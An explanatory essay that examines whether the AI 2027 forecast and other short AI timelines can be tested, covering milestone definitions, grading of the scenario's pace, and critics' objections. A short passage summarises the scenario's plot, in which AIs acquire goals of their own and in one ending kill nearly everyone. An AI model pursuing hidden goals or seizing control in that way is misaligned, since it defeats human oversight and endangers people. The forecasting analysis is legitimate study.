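# Can short AI timelines such as AI 2027 be tested within a few years, and what follows if the milestones do not arrive?

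## The forecasts, their milestones and their dates

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a given level of ability. Many researchers think the higher levels are decades away. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which academics' median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for machines that could take over every occupation. Forecasters with short timelines expect AI that can replace leading researchers, or most professionals, within a few years, and some have named dates that are now close.

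The best known of these forecasts is AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit. In the scenario, the leading AI company automates coding early in 2027 and about a year later has superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at every cognitive task. On 10 November 2026 the same group forecast that an AI able to replace the world's best AI researchers will probably arrive during 2027. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has predicted what it calls "powerful AI" by early 2027. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

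All of those dates will have passed by the spring of 2028. If no such system seems close by then, people who hold short timelines may say they were a year or two early, and doubters may say they were right all along. Whether we can conclude more than that depends partly on what each forecaster said would exist, and with what probability.

### The storyline of AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is the lead author of *AI 2027*. He wrote the scenario with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. Lifland ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard, and Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them readable. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say their goal is predictive accuracy, and argue that concrete predictions "make it possible to evaluate years later who was right". They wrote the story one period at a time,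 asking what would come next, then scrapped the result and did it again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain. In mid-2025 its AI agents are impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in use. They improve, especially at coding, and by early 2026 they make the company's software progress 50% faster. Lifland retold the rest in an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Early in 2027 the AIs come close to doing all of the company's coding, and China steals the leading model. Over the following months the AIs also take over the research, and each generation helps build a better one, a process called an intelligence explosion.

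By then the AIs have goals of their own, and OpenBrain has seen warning signs. A committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending the committee keeps racing, and the AIs kill nearly everyone in 2030. In the other it slows down for a few months and, with a good deal of luck, people keep control.

The later steps in this chain depend on the first, the automation of coding. AI research needs people to build and run experiments, and also to choose which ones are worth running and learn from the results. The AI Futures Project calls the second skill "research taste". Once AI does the coding, a company can run its experiments faster, so it takes less time to train an AI whose taste matches that of its best researchers. After that, human researchers no longer limit the pace. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, co-wrote the project's timelines forecast. FutureSearch's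 *AI 2027* calls superhuman coders "the first key piece in the story", though the company thought they were less likely to arrive soon than the main authors did.

If automated coding comes two years late, the later dates in the story slip too. But its arrival on time would not confirm those dates. According to the AI Futures Project, in December 2025 Lifland gave only a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow full coding automation within a year, and a 60% chance that it would follow within three.

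### What the milestones mean

The scenario's first milestone was the superhuman coder. The AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* defined this as an AI that finishes coding tasks, on average, thirty times faster than a company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run thirty copies of it for each research engineer, using 5% of its computing budget. A company with 200 research engineers would need to be able to run 6,000 copies, each doing in a day what the best engineer does in a month. The definition covers building experiments but not deciding which ones to run.

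In December 2025 the project released a new forecasting model and changed its headline milestone to the automated coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes this as an AI for which the leading company "would rather fire its human software engineers than forego AI usage for coding". This definition drops the thirtyfold numbers and only compares AI working alone with people working alone, so a company could reach the milestone and still employ all its engineers if engineers and AI together did better than either alone. In the same update, Lifland calls the superhuman coder "similar but somewhat stronger", so a given date for the automated coder is a slightly weaker claim than the same date for the superhuman coder.

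The definition of the superhuman AI researcher changed in a similar but less obvious way. It originally had to match the company's best researchers if they were made thirty times faster and thirty times more numerous. Since December 2025 it has only had to match the best researchers as they are. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, roughly define it as the point at which a company would rather rely wholly on AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers without any AI. They now expect this milestone in 2027, and it is easier to reach than the one of the same name in the original scenario.

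Top-expert-dominating AI is an AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks", not only at AI research. To make this checkable in principle, the AI Futures Project adds a thought experiment in which the system gets a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, and could then fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States. It would not have to do all those jobs at once, since there may not be enough chips. In the project's charts, AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means this milestone. Elsewhere the project mostly avoids the term because people define it so differently.

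### Median and mode

A forecast of this kind is a probability distribution over many possible years, and a single date is a summary of it. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029, 10% in 2030, and smaller chances for each year after that, with some probability left over for "never". The most likely year, called the mode, is 2027, even though the forecaster sees an 80% chance that the milestone will not arrive that year. The median, the date by which the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived, falls in 2030, because the chances add up to 47% by the end of 2029 and 57% by the end of 2030.

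AI forecasts tend to be lopsided, since an event can come only a little sooner than expected but may come much later. In December 2025, Lifland's own median for the arrival of the automated coder was mid-2032. His 10% point was five years earlier, in mid-2027, and his 90% point was more than fifty years later, in 2085.

The year in AI 2027 was Kokotajlo's mode, the single year he thought most likely. When the team began writing, it was also his median. By publication his median had moved to 2028, but Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that they kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode and "because it would be annoying to change". The other authors had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning faster than about four in five of the futures they thought possible. His launch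 post distinguished the mode from the median, but the scenario's website did not explain the difference until a note in November 2025.

The way the scenario was written also tends to make its dates too early. Lifland gave AXRP the example of a drastic event with a 3% chance of happening in any month. An author who writes down the likeliest outcome each month will always leave it out, yet over two years such an event is slightly more likely than not to occur. Some surprises would speed AI up. But a war or a tight new law could delay it by years, and it is hard to think of a surprise that would bring it forward by as much in a scenario that is already this fast.

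### Time horizon, uplift and capabilities indices

Forecasters cannot observe a superhuman coder before it exists, so they extrapolate from things they can measure now.

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A model with a 50% horizon of four hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours, however long the model itself takes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known series, mostly on software tasks. The AI Futures Project relied heavily on that series in its earlier forecasts, but an AI that beats people at coding tasks of every length has no finite horizon, so it had to guess which point on METR's curve corresponds to full automation. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the curve also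 overstates what AI can do in real research work.

Uplift is how many times faster people, or a whole company, work with AI than without it. Since August 2026 it has been the AI Futures Project's preferred guide to the automated coder. The simple version of the calculation takes three numbers, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* lists Kokotajlo's median estimates for them:

- Coding uplift today is 2, meaning that engineers do their coding twice as fast as they would without AI.
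- The gain from AI (uplift minus 1) doubles every five months.
- An automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20.

The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2 doublings. At five months per doubling, that takes 21 months from August 2026, so the automated coder arrives in the spring of 2028. With a doubling time of three and a half months, the project's estimate from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the same calculation gives late 2027. The project's full model also allows for progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the work.

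Coding uplift speeds up a company's overall progress by much less than it speeds up coding. Engineers who code twice as fast still have to wait for experiments to run on a limited supply of chips.

A capabilities index combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. Epoch AI, a research institute, publishes the best-known index, and in August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that it was rising by 15 points a year. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* notes that METR used Anthropic's own version when it studied the company. An index helps show whether progress has sped up, but a separate estimate is needed to say what score would correspond to an automated coder.

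### The dates at the end of 2026

The AI Futures Project's latest forecasts are mainly a response to a METR report of 5 November 2026, which followed eleven weeks that four METR researchers spent at Anthropic. According to Rodriguez's summary in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, they found that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The AI Futures Project's dates had moved later during 2025 and somewhat earlier during 2026, and five days after the report they were back at 2027.

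Anthropic's prediction of AGI by early 2027 is older. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research attributes it to the company and to its leaders Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, and gave it about a 6% chance of coming true. Redwood made that estimate before METR's report. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI repeated its target for an automated researcher.

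Two further sources give forecasts from outside the AI companies and the AI Futures Project. Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, runs long-standing questions on general AI, and the medians below come from its July 2026 question list. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May and reported the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026).

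| Forecaster | What will exist | Date | Whose definition | What kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2025 | Full automation of coding | Early 2027 | AI Futures Project (superhuman coder) | Scenario, set at the mode |
| AI Futures Project, April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | Late 2027 | AI Futures Project | Scenario, set at the mode |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | AI Futures Project (the lower bar) | Forecast, if nobody deliberately slows down |
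| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | AI Futures Project | Forecast, if nobody deliberately slows down |
| Anthropic | "Powerful AI" | Early 2027 | Anthropic | Company prediction |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | By March 2028 | OpenAI | Company target |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | Metaculus question rules | Median of about 1,800 forecasters |
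| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | Metaculus question rules | Median of about 1,900 forecasters |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AGI: better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute | Median expert, if AGI arrives before 2100 |

The dates in the table are not all for the same event, so the 23-year gap between 2027 and 2050 overstates the disagreement. An AI could take over AI research and still be worse than a very good lawyer or architect, while the institute's definition requires it to beat them all. However, the 2050 figure assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which makes the gap look smaller. The panel's median probability of that was 80%, so the experts gave AGI by 2050 half of that, or very roughly 40%. Without the assumption, their median date would be later.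 The Metaculus and expert figures predate METR's report and may have changed since.

Even people who accept METR's findings and use the AI Futures Project's milestones disagree about 2027. Zvi Mowshowitz, who covered the new forecasts on his blog thezvi in November 2026, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, provided nobody slows the work down.

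The AI Futures Project's forecasts now describe what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Until August 2026 the project had not made clear whether its dates allowed for a political slowdown, and some of its authors were making a different assumption from the one its documents implied. This condition matters for any test because the same authors are calling for companies to pause or slow down. If companies do so in 2027, the year could end without a superhuman AI researcher, and the forecast would be neither right nor wrong.

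## The forecasters' case that a dated scenario can be graded as it unfolds

Kokotajlo and his co-authors think people can start testing their forecast before the end of 2027. Because the scenario is told month by month, it makes claims about mid-2025, late 2025 and early 2026 that can be checked while the main prediction is still open, whereas a bare date can't be checked until it arrives.

In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo describe a four-step method. The forecaster writes a detailed trajectory, waits, and then checks whether events are roughly following it and, if so, estimates how fast. The last step is to move the rest of the forecast earlier or later to match. If events that take nine months in the scenario take twelve in reality, the pace is 75%, and the remaining events should take a third longer than in the scenario.

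Grading a dated scenario as it unfolds lets forecasters detect errors early and measure them. A forecaster who learns in early 2026 that progress is running at two-thirds of the scenario's pace can name a later date then, instead of explaining in January 2028 why the prediction failed. But the comparison of pace is only meaningful if events are developing in the way the scenario describes, and deciding whether they are takes judgment.

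### A forecast from 2021

Kokotajlo had written a dated scenario before, a 2021 blog post called "What 2026 Looks Like" that covered the next five years of AI. ChatGPT did not exist yet, and language models could continue a passage of text but could not hold a conversation or reliably add single-digit numbers. In his launch post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that a reader who missed the date could mistake the forecast for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the four years that followed. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year after he wrote the forecast.

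Alexander also listed the predictions that Kokotajlo got wrong. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not come. He has admitted that propaganda was less effective than feared, and he confirmed in a comment on Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, that he was referring to this older scenario and not AI 2027.

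This good record is a large part of why people took AI 2027 seriously, but it consists of one forecast by one person, and that forecast became famous because it did well. Alexander said the team had no illusions that they would be as lucky the second time. The 2021 post also stopped at 2026, and AI 2027 is the sequel Kokotajlo had promised about 2027 and after, so his record doesn't cover the sudden acceleration that the new scenario depends on.

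### The February 2026 grading

By February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo had compared the first nine months of the AI 2027 scenario with actual events. They used 15 quantitative predictions, with a cutoff at the end of 2025, to estimate a pace multiplier, where 1 means progress is on schedule and 0.5 means it is half as fast as the scenario predicted.

The leading company's valuation shows how such grading works. In the scenario, it reaches $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April and $500 billion as of October. The rise took about six months instead of the predicted two or three, and Lifland later graded the valuation prediction at 44%. OpenAI's annualized revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

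AI 2027's worst benchmark forecast was for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source software that a model has to fix. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13. Forecasters in a separate survey also expected too much, predicting 88% by the end of the year when the actual figure was 81%. OpenAI has since said that the benchmark has flawed tests and that models have seen some of the answers in training, so it was a poor measure in any case.

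The grade for time horizon depends on which of two lines we compare it with. When the authors published AI 2027 they shared a graph of how the 80% time horizon would grow, and the graph contained an error that made the line too steep. METR's measurements ran at 0.66 of the pace of that line. They ran at 1.04 of the pace of a central trajectory from the authors' own model, one that reaches the superhuman coder in March 2027. So the same data are either a third behind schedule or slightly ahead of it. The second comparison says more about whether the model was any good. But the steeper line is the one people saw in April 2025, and if we want forecasters to be accountable for what they published, 0.66 is the fairer grade. (What time horizons are worth as evidence is a separate matter, and a later section deals with it.)

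Compute, meaning the chips and processing power that AI companies use, was mostly on schedule. The forecasts were quite specific. The AI Futures Project's *Compute Forecast*, for example, projects that the world's stock will grow by a factor of 2.25 each year, from the equivalent of 10 million of Nvidia's H100 chips to 100 million by the end of 2027. The possible exception was the size of the largest training run. The forecasters' best guess was that no leading company had done one substantially larger than the run behind GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, but they were very unsure because companies disclose so little.

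Uplift in AI research was far behind, with a grade of 17%. I discuss the argument over that figure in a subsection below.

To get one number, the authors averaged within categories, such as compute or revenue and valuation, and then across them. The result was between 58% and 66%, depending on the kind of average, and they summarized it as "roughly 65%". Across the individual predictions, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. These figures are higher because 7 of the 15 predictions concern compute, where the scenario did well.

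### From a pace to a date

The scenario, published in April 2025, has coding fully automated around January 2027, 21 months after publication, and superintelligence at the end of 2027, 33 months after. Dividing these intervals by a pace of 0.65 gives about 32 and 51 months, which moves coding automation to December 2027 and superintelligence to mid-2029. The table repeats the calculation for other paces.

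| Pace | Coding automated (scenario: January 2027) | Superintelligence (scenario: end of 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | March 2028 | November 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |

At 65% of the scenario's pace, getting from automated coding to superintelligence also takes longer, about a year and a half instead of a year. If we start from March 2027 for the superhuman coder, as in the time-horizon trajectory above, the dates for coding automation move about three months later.

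Lifland and Kokotajlo then adjusted this answer because they expected the growth of training compute and of companies' research staff to slow down. A pace measured in 2025 reflects that year's growth in both, so if it slows, progress should fall below 65% of the scenario's speed, at least until AI itself starts to make up the difference. To estimate the effect, they set their forecasting model to reproduce the stretched dates with no slowdown, then added the slowdown. This moved takeoff, their word for the period from automated coding to superintelligence, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. They noted that the model leaves out AI speeding up chip design, which would shorten the last part of takeoff.

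This adjustment seems right to me in principle, but it means the February date came partly from the grading and partly from a model, which could be wrong for reasons the grading would not reveal.

Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reported the two-thirds pace and then said that the authors had moved their AGI forecast to between 2029 and 2032, a range that matches neither the stretched dates nor the adjusted ones. The range probably comes from Kokotajlo's and Lifland's personal medians, which were for when coding would be automated rather than for AGI, and which drew on much more than the grading.

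In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and put the pace at roughly 70–90%, depending on the metrics and the method of averaging. At 75%, the same division as above gave coding automation in mid-2027. February's estimate of mid-2028 included an adjustment for slowing compute, but the August estimate did not. Without that adjustment in either estimate, the date moved four months earlier, from December 2027 to August 2027.

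Part of the rise from 65% came from AI progress speeding up. Lifland said in his exchange on Second Thoughts that revenue had pulled further ahead of the scenario and that valuations were close to the $1 trillion it projected for April 2026. But the AI Futures Project also changed what it counted. It dropped the benchmark predictions from mid-2025, which included the SWE-bench miss, and the compute predictions from late 2025, which were mostly hits. It also stopped grading the compute of the leading Chinese company, for lack of data. Some of these changes raise the average and some lower it, so it's hard to tell how much of the rise came from faster progress.

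Kokotajlo used the result in his August forecast, but the 75% figure moved his own date only one month earlier. He was struck that the stretched dates agreed with the three methods in the project's model, which extrapolate time horizon, uplift and revenue. I think the agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the February grading also covered those three measures and so relied on much of the same evidence.

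### Weights, easy predictions and self-grading

The choice of average alone shifts the date by 11 months. Coding automation would come in May 2027 at 84%, the highest of the aggregates, and in April 2028 at 58%, the lowest.

Lifland and Kokotajlo defend their choice by arguing that we can be fairly sure how many chips companies will have, but much less sure what AI a given number of chips will produce. Seven predictions about chips, they conclude, should not count for nearly half the grade. This argument is reasonable. If the compute predictions averaged exactly 1, the other eight, which bear on what AI can do, must have averaged about 0.53 to give an overall mean of 0.75. The choice also made their own forecast look worse, so they are unlikely to have made it to flatter themselves.

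Benchmarks raise a different weighting problem. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that people can have long timelines either because they expect benchmark scores to rise slowly, or because they expect scores to rise fast but think they have little to do with human-level AI. A low score on SWE-bench is evidence against a forecaster who relied on fast benchmark progress, but a high score would not count against the second group. Forecasters as a whole overshot on 2025 benchmarks, but the analysis does not treat this as a reason for them to change their minds much.

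The qualitative predictions did better than the quantitative ones, and Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of them to be on pace. For mid-2025, they had predicted that companies would advertise AI agents as personal assistants but struggle to find users for them, while coding agents quietly changed how programmers work. Observer independently judged that this prediction of uneven success held up best, citing a shopping feature that OpenAI tested with Walmart, with poor results. The scenario clearly missed on some points, including the size of the leading company's lead. It has rivals three to nine months behind, but Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the real gap at the end of 2025 was zero to two months.

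Still, some of the hits were easy to get right. AI 2027 has a long passage about how companies train models to follow a written specification, which the forecasters admitted was already true when they published it. Other predictions were vague enough to argue over. One reader on the AI Futures Project's blog gave a low mark to the prediction that companies would "frequently" update their models, because he had taken it to mean continual learning. Kokotajlo answered that continual learning arrives in early 2027 in the scenario, so nobody should have taken the 2025 prediction to mean that.

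Another reader there made a better objection. On the project's chart, Agent-1, the model that the fictional company finishes in late 2025, has an 80% time horizon of between a week and a month of work. No real model was close to that, yet the predictions about Agent-1 were graded mostly correct. This must be because a description such as "good at many things but great at helping with AI research" can fit a much weaker system than the one in the story. I think this is a serious weakness in the qualitative half of the grading, because that half is supposed to show that real events are following the scenario.

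A third reader thought *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* was generous about bioweapons. It called that prediction on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had moved their models to higher risk levels. But Anthropic had done so as a precaution, saying only that it could not rule out the need for the higher level. A commenter on the paper's copy on the forum LessWrong noted that nobody can grade the claims about alignment, meaning whether a model really has the goals its makers intended, until something goes wrong.

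All of this matters more because Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own forecast. The annual State of AI Report (2026) also grades its own predictions. Each one names an event, a threshold and a deadline so that it can be checked within about a year, and the wording is never edited afterwards. Even so, of the ten predictions graded in 2026, two were hits, three were misses and five were "partials", which the report tells readers to treat with suspicion. AI 2027 is worded more loosely, which leaves more room for judgment, but Lifland and Kokotajlo provide a public spreadsheet of every quantitative prediction and how they resolved it, so a critic who disagrees with a grade can change it and recalculate.

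### The argument over 17%

In 2026 Second Thoughts argued that the 65% average obscured slow progress on uplift, which was at only 17% of the predicted level by the forecasters' own estimate. Uplift was, in its view, the most important part of the forecast because the whole scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development. It argued that the rest of the average came largely from measures such as benchmark scores and data centers.

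Kokotajlo and Lifland gave slightly different replies in the comments. Kokotajlo said uplift had grown at about the rate they expected but from a lower starting point, because they now thought AI had been helping less in April 2025 than they had believed at the time. Lifland gave the same cause but said the number meant a pace "17% slower than we predicted", which would be a grade of 83%.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that in April 2025 the authors thought AI was making research 1.3 times as fast, and predicted 1.6 times by the end of the year. They now think the true figure was 1.05 in April and 1.35 in December. Uplift rose by 0.3, as predicted. But measured from the original estimate of 1.3, it rose by only 0.05, which is a sixth of the predicted rise, so the grade is 17%. This fits Kokotajlo's account and the grading post's remark that uplift at the end of 2025 was about where they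 had thought it was at the start. It doesn't fit a shortfall of 17%, so Lifland's phrase was probably a slip. The 17% is also not the ratio of actual to predicted uplift, which in this example would be 1.35 to 1.6. The blogger accepted that he had misread the figure and corrected his post.

The grade is too harsh as a measure of how fast AI progressed in 2025. But the mistake about the starting level of uplift was real, and it affects the forecast date, because an uplift that starts lower and rises at the same rate takes longer to reach any given level. The mistake predates the publication of a METR trial in which AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced programmers down. The forecast depends most on uplift, which is also the hardest quantity to grade. Lifland stressed that it is an educated guess, since nobody can observe it directly the way they can observe revenue.

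### Checks by other forecasters

After one year, FutureSearch, which had doubted the early dates from the start, listed parallels between the scenario and the news in its *AI 2027 Update* (2026), and some of them are close. In the scenario, AI learns to hack as a side effect of learning to code. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious security flaws, and put this down to general improvements in coding and reasoning. Anthropic then limited access to about 40 organizations, much as the fictional company keeps a later model to itself.

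Other parallels are looser, and anyone who searches a long scenario for resemblances will find some. In the scenario, people sympathetic to AI safety lose their positions in 2027. FutureSearch matched this with the Pentagon's decision in February 2026 to label Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused some of the Pentagon's terms. A federal judge later blocked that decision. Both events involve safety and politics, but a government blacklisting a company differs from a company sidelining its staff.

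FutureSearch's author wrote that, as a forecaster, he found it hard to evaluate a story for accuracy because he could not measure how many details were right or how close they came. He also noted that China, which has a major role in the scenario, had been largely absent. He moved his own forecast for the superhuman coder from 2032 to 2031, which seems a modest change given what he called an unnerving number of parallels, and he still thought March 2027 unlikely.

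The AI Futures Project found some of the same gaps in August. It called the "Coding Automation" chapter for early 2026 very accurate and the mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", more of a miss. In that chapter China's government merges the country's AI projects and gives them priority for chips, and the forecasters thought they would have heard if that had happened. Their largest quantitative error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI. The survey they had chosen showed no change, and they wondered whether they should have picked a different measure.

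Forecasters can also build checkpoints for a prediction that came without any. Anthropic had predicted powerful AI by early 2027 without giving intermediate milestones. In late 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, worked backwards from that date to supply them. Greenblatt doubted the prediction, which makes his milestones a stricter test than self-grading, but Anthropic could object that it never agreed to them. By August 2026 Greenblatt's private estimate, which Kokotajlo cited, was that AI had sped up research labor at AI companies by a factor of 1.7. Kokotajlo's figure for an automated coder is a coding uplift of about 20. Coding uplift is higher than uplift for research labor as a whole, but the gap was still very large with only about half a year left.

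A forecast with a pace below 100% can still be more accurate than its rivals. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected less than happened. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and not by much. AI 2027 is a very fast scenario, so progress at three-quarters of its speed can still be well ahead of what most people predicted.

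### What the end of 2026 can show

In February the forecasters listed what they would watch next. For the end of 2026, the scenario has an uplift of 1.9 for AI software research, and a leading company with $55 billion in annualized revenue and a $2.5 trillion valuation. The 80% time horizon again depends on the model used. The April 2025 model gives about three working weeks, while a trajectory at AI 2027's speed reaches about a year in the newer model. A three-month horizon would therefore be far ahead of schedule under the April 2025 model and far behind under the newer one.

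The grades can also change quickly. In February a LessWrong commenter asked how much the estimates would swing with each new piece of evidence, and the uplift estimate has since swung a lot. In August uplift was still well behind the other metrics. In November Lifland and colleagues concluded that, if METR's estimates about Anthropic are right, AI now makes the company's overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given that less than a 4% chance.

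Even with better measurements, the pace multiplier would still apply a speed measured on the ordinary part of AI 2027 to the extraordinary part. A reader of Second Thoughts described the scenario as two stories, one in which things carry on fairly normally until early 2027 and one in which AI suddenly takes over most office work, and objected that the first could come true without the second. The multiplier assumes that they go together. Lifland expects a good deal of evidence about the second part to appear before it happens, but he thinks people will need care to interpret it and worries that in practice they won't change their minds.

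He and Kokotajlo expected to learn a lot from the 2026 indicators, but guessed that at the end of the year it would still be difficult to be highly confident about whether takeoff would begin in 2027.

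## The critics' case that the forecast cannot clearly fail

Critics of AI 2027 doubt that its predictions are definite enough to test. Some say the story is so detailed that it would mean little whether events matched it or not. Others say that the data do not support the curve behind its dates, or that its authors allow for so many outcomes that none could prove them wrong.

### A long chain of events

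Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long doubted that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, will lead to human-level AI. Soon after the scenario came out, he called it "a work of fiction, not a work of science" in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*. He complained that the story moves through five AI systems, each far better than the last, without explaining how anyone could build them. One of them improves because data centers generate training data day and night, but Marcus pointed out that this works best in fields such as mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers.

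Marcus also calculated the scenario's odds. If it needs eight independent things to happen, each with a 1 in 20 chance, the chance of all eight is 0.05⁸, or about 1 in 26 billion. He concluded that an asteroid was far more likely to hit him than the scenario was to come true, and he thought 1 in 20 was generous.

A detailed scenario is hard to grade because each added detail makes the whole story less likely, even though vivid details often make it feel more likely. If a scenario makes 20 independent predictions, each with an 80% chance of coming true, the chance that all 20 come true is only about 1%. Even a forecaster who has the odds exactly right should expect about four misses. We therefore can't learn much about whether the forecaster understands AI from a few misses, or from a few hits if people with very different views would have made the same predictions.

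But Marcus's figure is far too low because it treats the events as independent, an assumption he said he made for simplicity. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI progress is fast and a 70% chance that it is slow, and that each of the eight events has a 90% chance of happening if progress is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. Each event then has a 34% chance overall. Multiplying the eight chances together gives about 1 in 5,600, but the real chance of all eight happening is about 13%, because they all depend on how fast AI progresses. Many of the AI advances in the scenario are linked in this way.

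His calculation also covers the whole story, including an ending in which AIs keep bioengineered, human-like creatures as pets. He found the claim about coding more plausible. He wrote that the scenario's appendix made "a decent argument that we might have machines for superhuman coding by 2027", though this supports only the possibility that they arrive by then. That claim could hold even if much of the plot fails. For example, the company could still automate its coding if China never steals the leading model.

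Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that they describe "one of many possible futures", and accept this limitation in order to make claims that people can check. They compare the exercise to the US military's war games about Taiwan, which can be useful even if no real war would follow the script. On this view, the claim to test is how fast AI improves, and the details are meant to make that speed measurable.

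That answers part of the objection well. Marcus wrote that if AI agents were not "great" at AI research by the end of 2025, everything later in the story would be delayed. The AI 2027 forecasters agree, and their pace multiplier is meant to measure the delay. In their own grading, uplift was well behind schedule at that point, so Marcus was right about that step. However, if they don't count mismatches between the plot and real events against the forecast, they can't count matches in its favor. The parallels that FutureSearch found between the story and the news are therefore weak evidence.

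### A curve that reaches infinity

The most detailed criticism came in June 2025 from a physicist writing as titotal, who examined the model behind the dates. The simpler version of the model extended METR's time horizons until they were long enough for a superhuman coder. It started with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. In some simulations the doubling time stayed the same, apart from any effect of AI speeding up research. In others, which got 45% of the weight, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, which the forecasters call superexponential growth.

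On the second assumption, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next about 4.1, the next about 3.6, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months in total. The table shows the resulting horizons, leaving out any speed-up from AI and counting 2,000 working hours in a year.

| Months from the start | Horizon if the doubling time is constant | Horizon if each doubling is 10% quicker |
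|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 5 years |
| 42 | 160 hours | About 7,000 years |
| 45 | 256 hours | Infinite |

The two curves are close for the first year, when there is the most data to check them against, and then separate very quickly.

This shape also makes other inputs matter much less than they should. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, while his co-author Nikola Jurkovic thought a month and a half would be enough. Getting from the lower figure to the higher one takes 28 months with a constant doubling time, but less than eight with the accelerating curve. titotal noted that even if today's horizon were 15 billionths of a second instead of 15 minutes, the curve would still reach infinity after 45 months, because that time depends only on the first doubling time and the 10% by which each later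 doubling shortens. The original model treated the 10% as certain.

METR's series had only 11 data points at the time, and titotal fitted two different curves to them about equally well, so the data could not show which was right. By 2030, one curve reaches infinity and the other a time horizon of a few months. In all, titotal drew six possible futures, without endorsing any, in which the arrival of the superhuman coder ranged from 2026 to never.

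The forecasters' preferred version of the model was more complicated but also relied heavily on judgment. Its description included a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research engineering, but titotal found that the simulation did not use the fit. The forecasters had instead entered their own dates for when AI would match the best human scores. They later said they had adjusted the fitted dates by intuition and should have explained this more clearly.

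### What the forecasters changed

Lifland and Kokotajlo replied in full in December 2025, in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They agreed that many curves fit the data and said they would happily have published that part of the critique on their own blog. They also paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each for finding mistakes.

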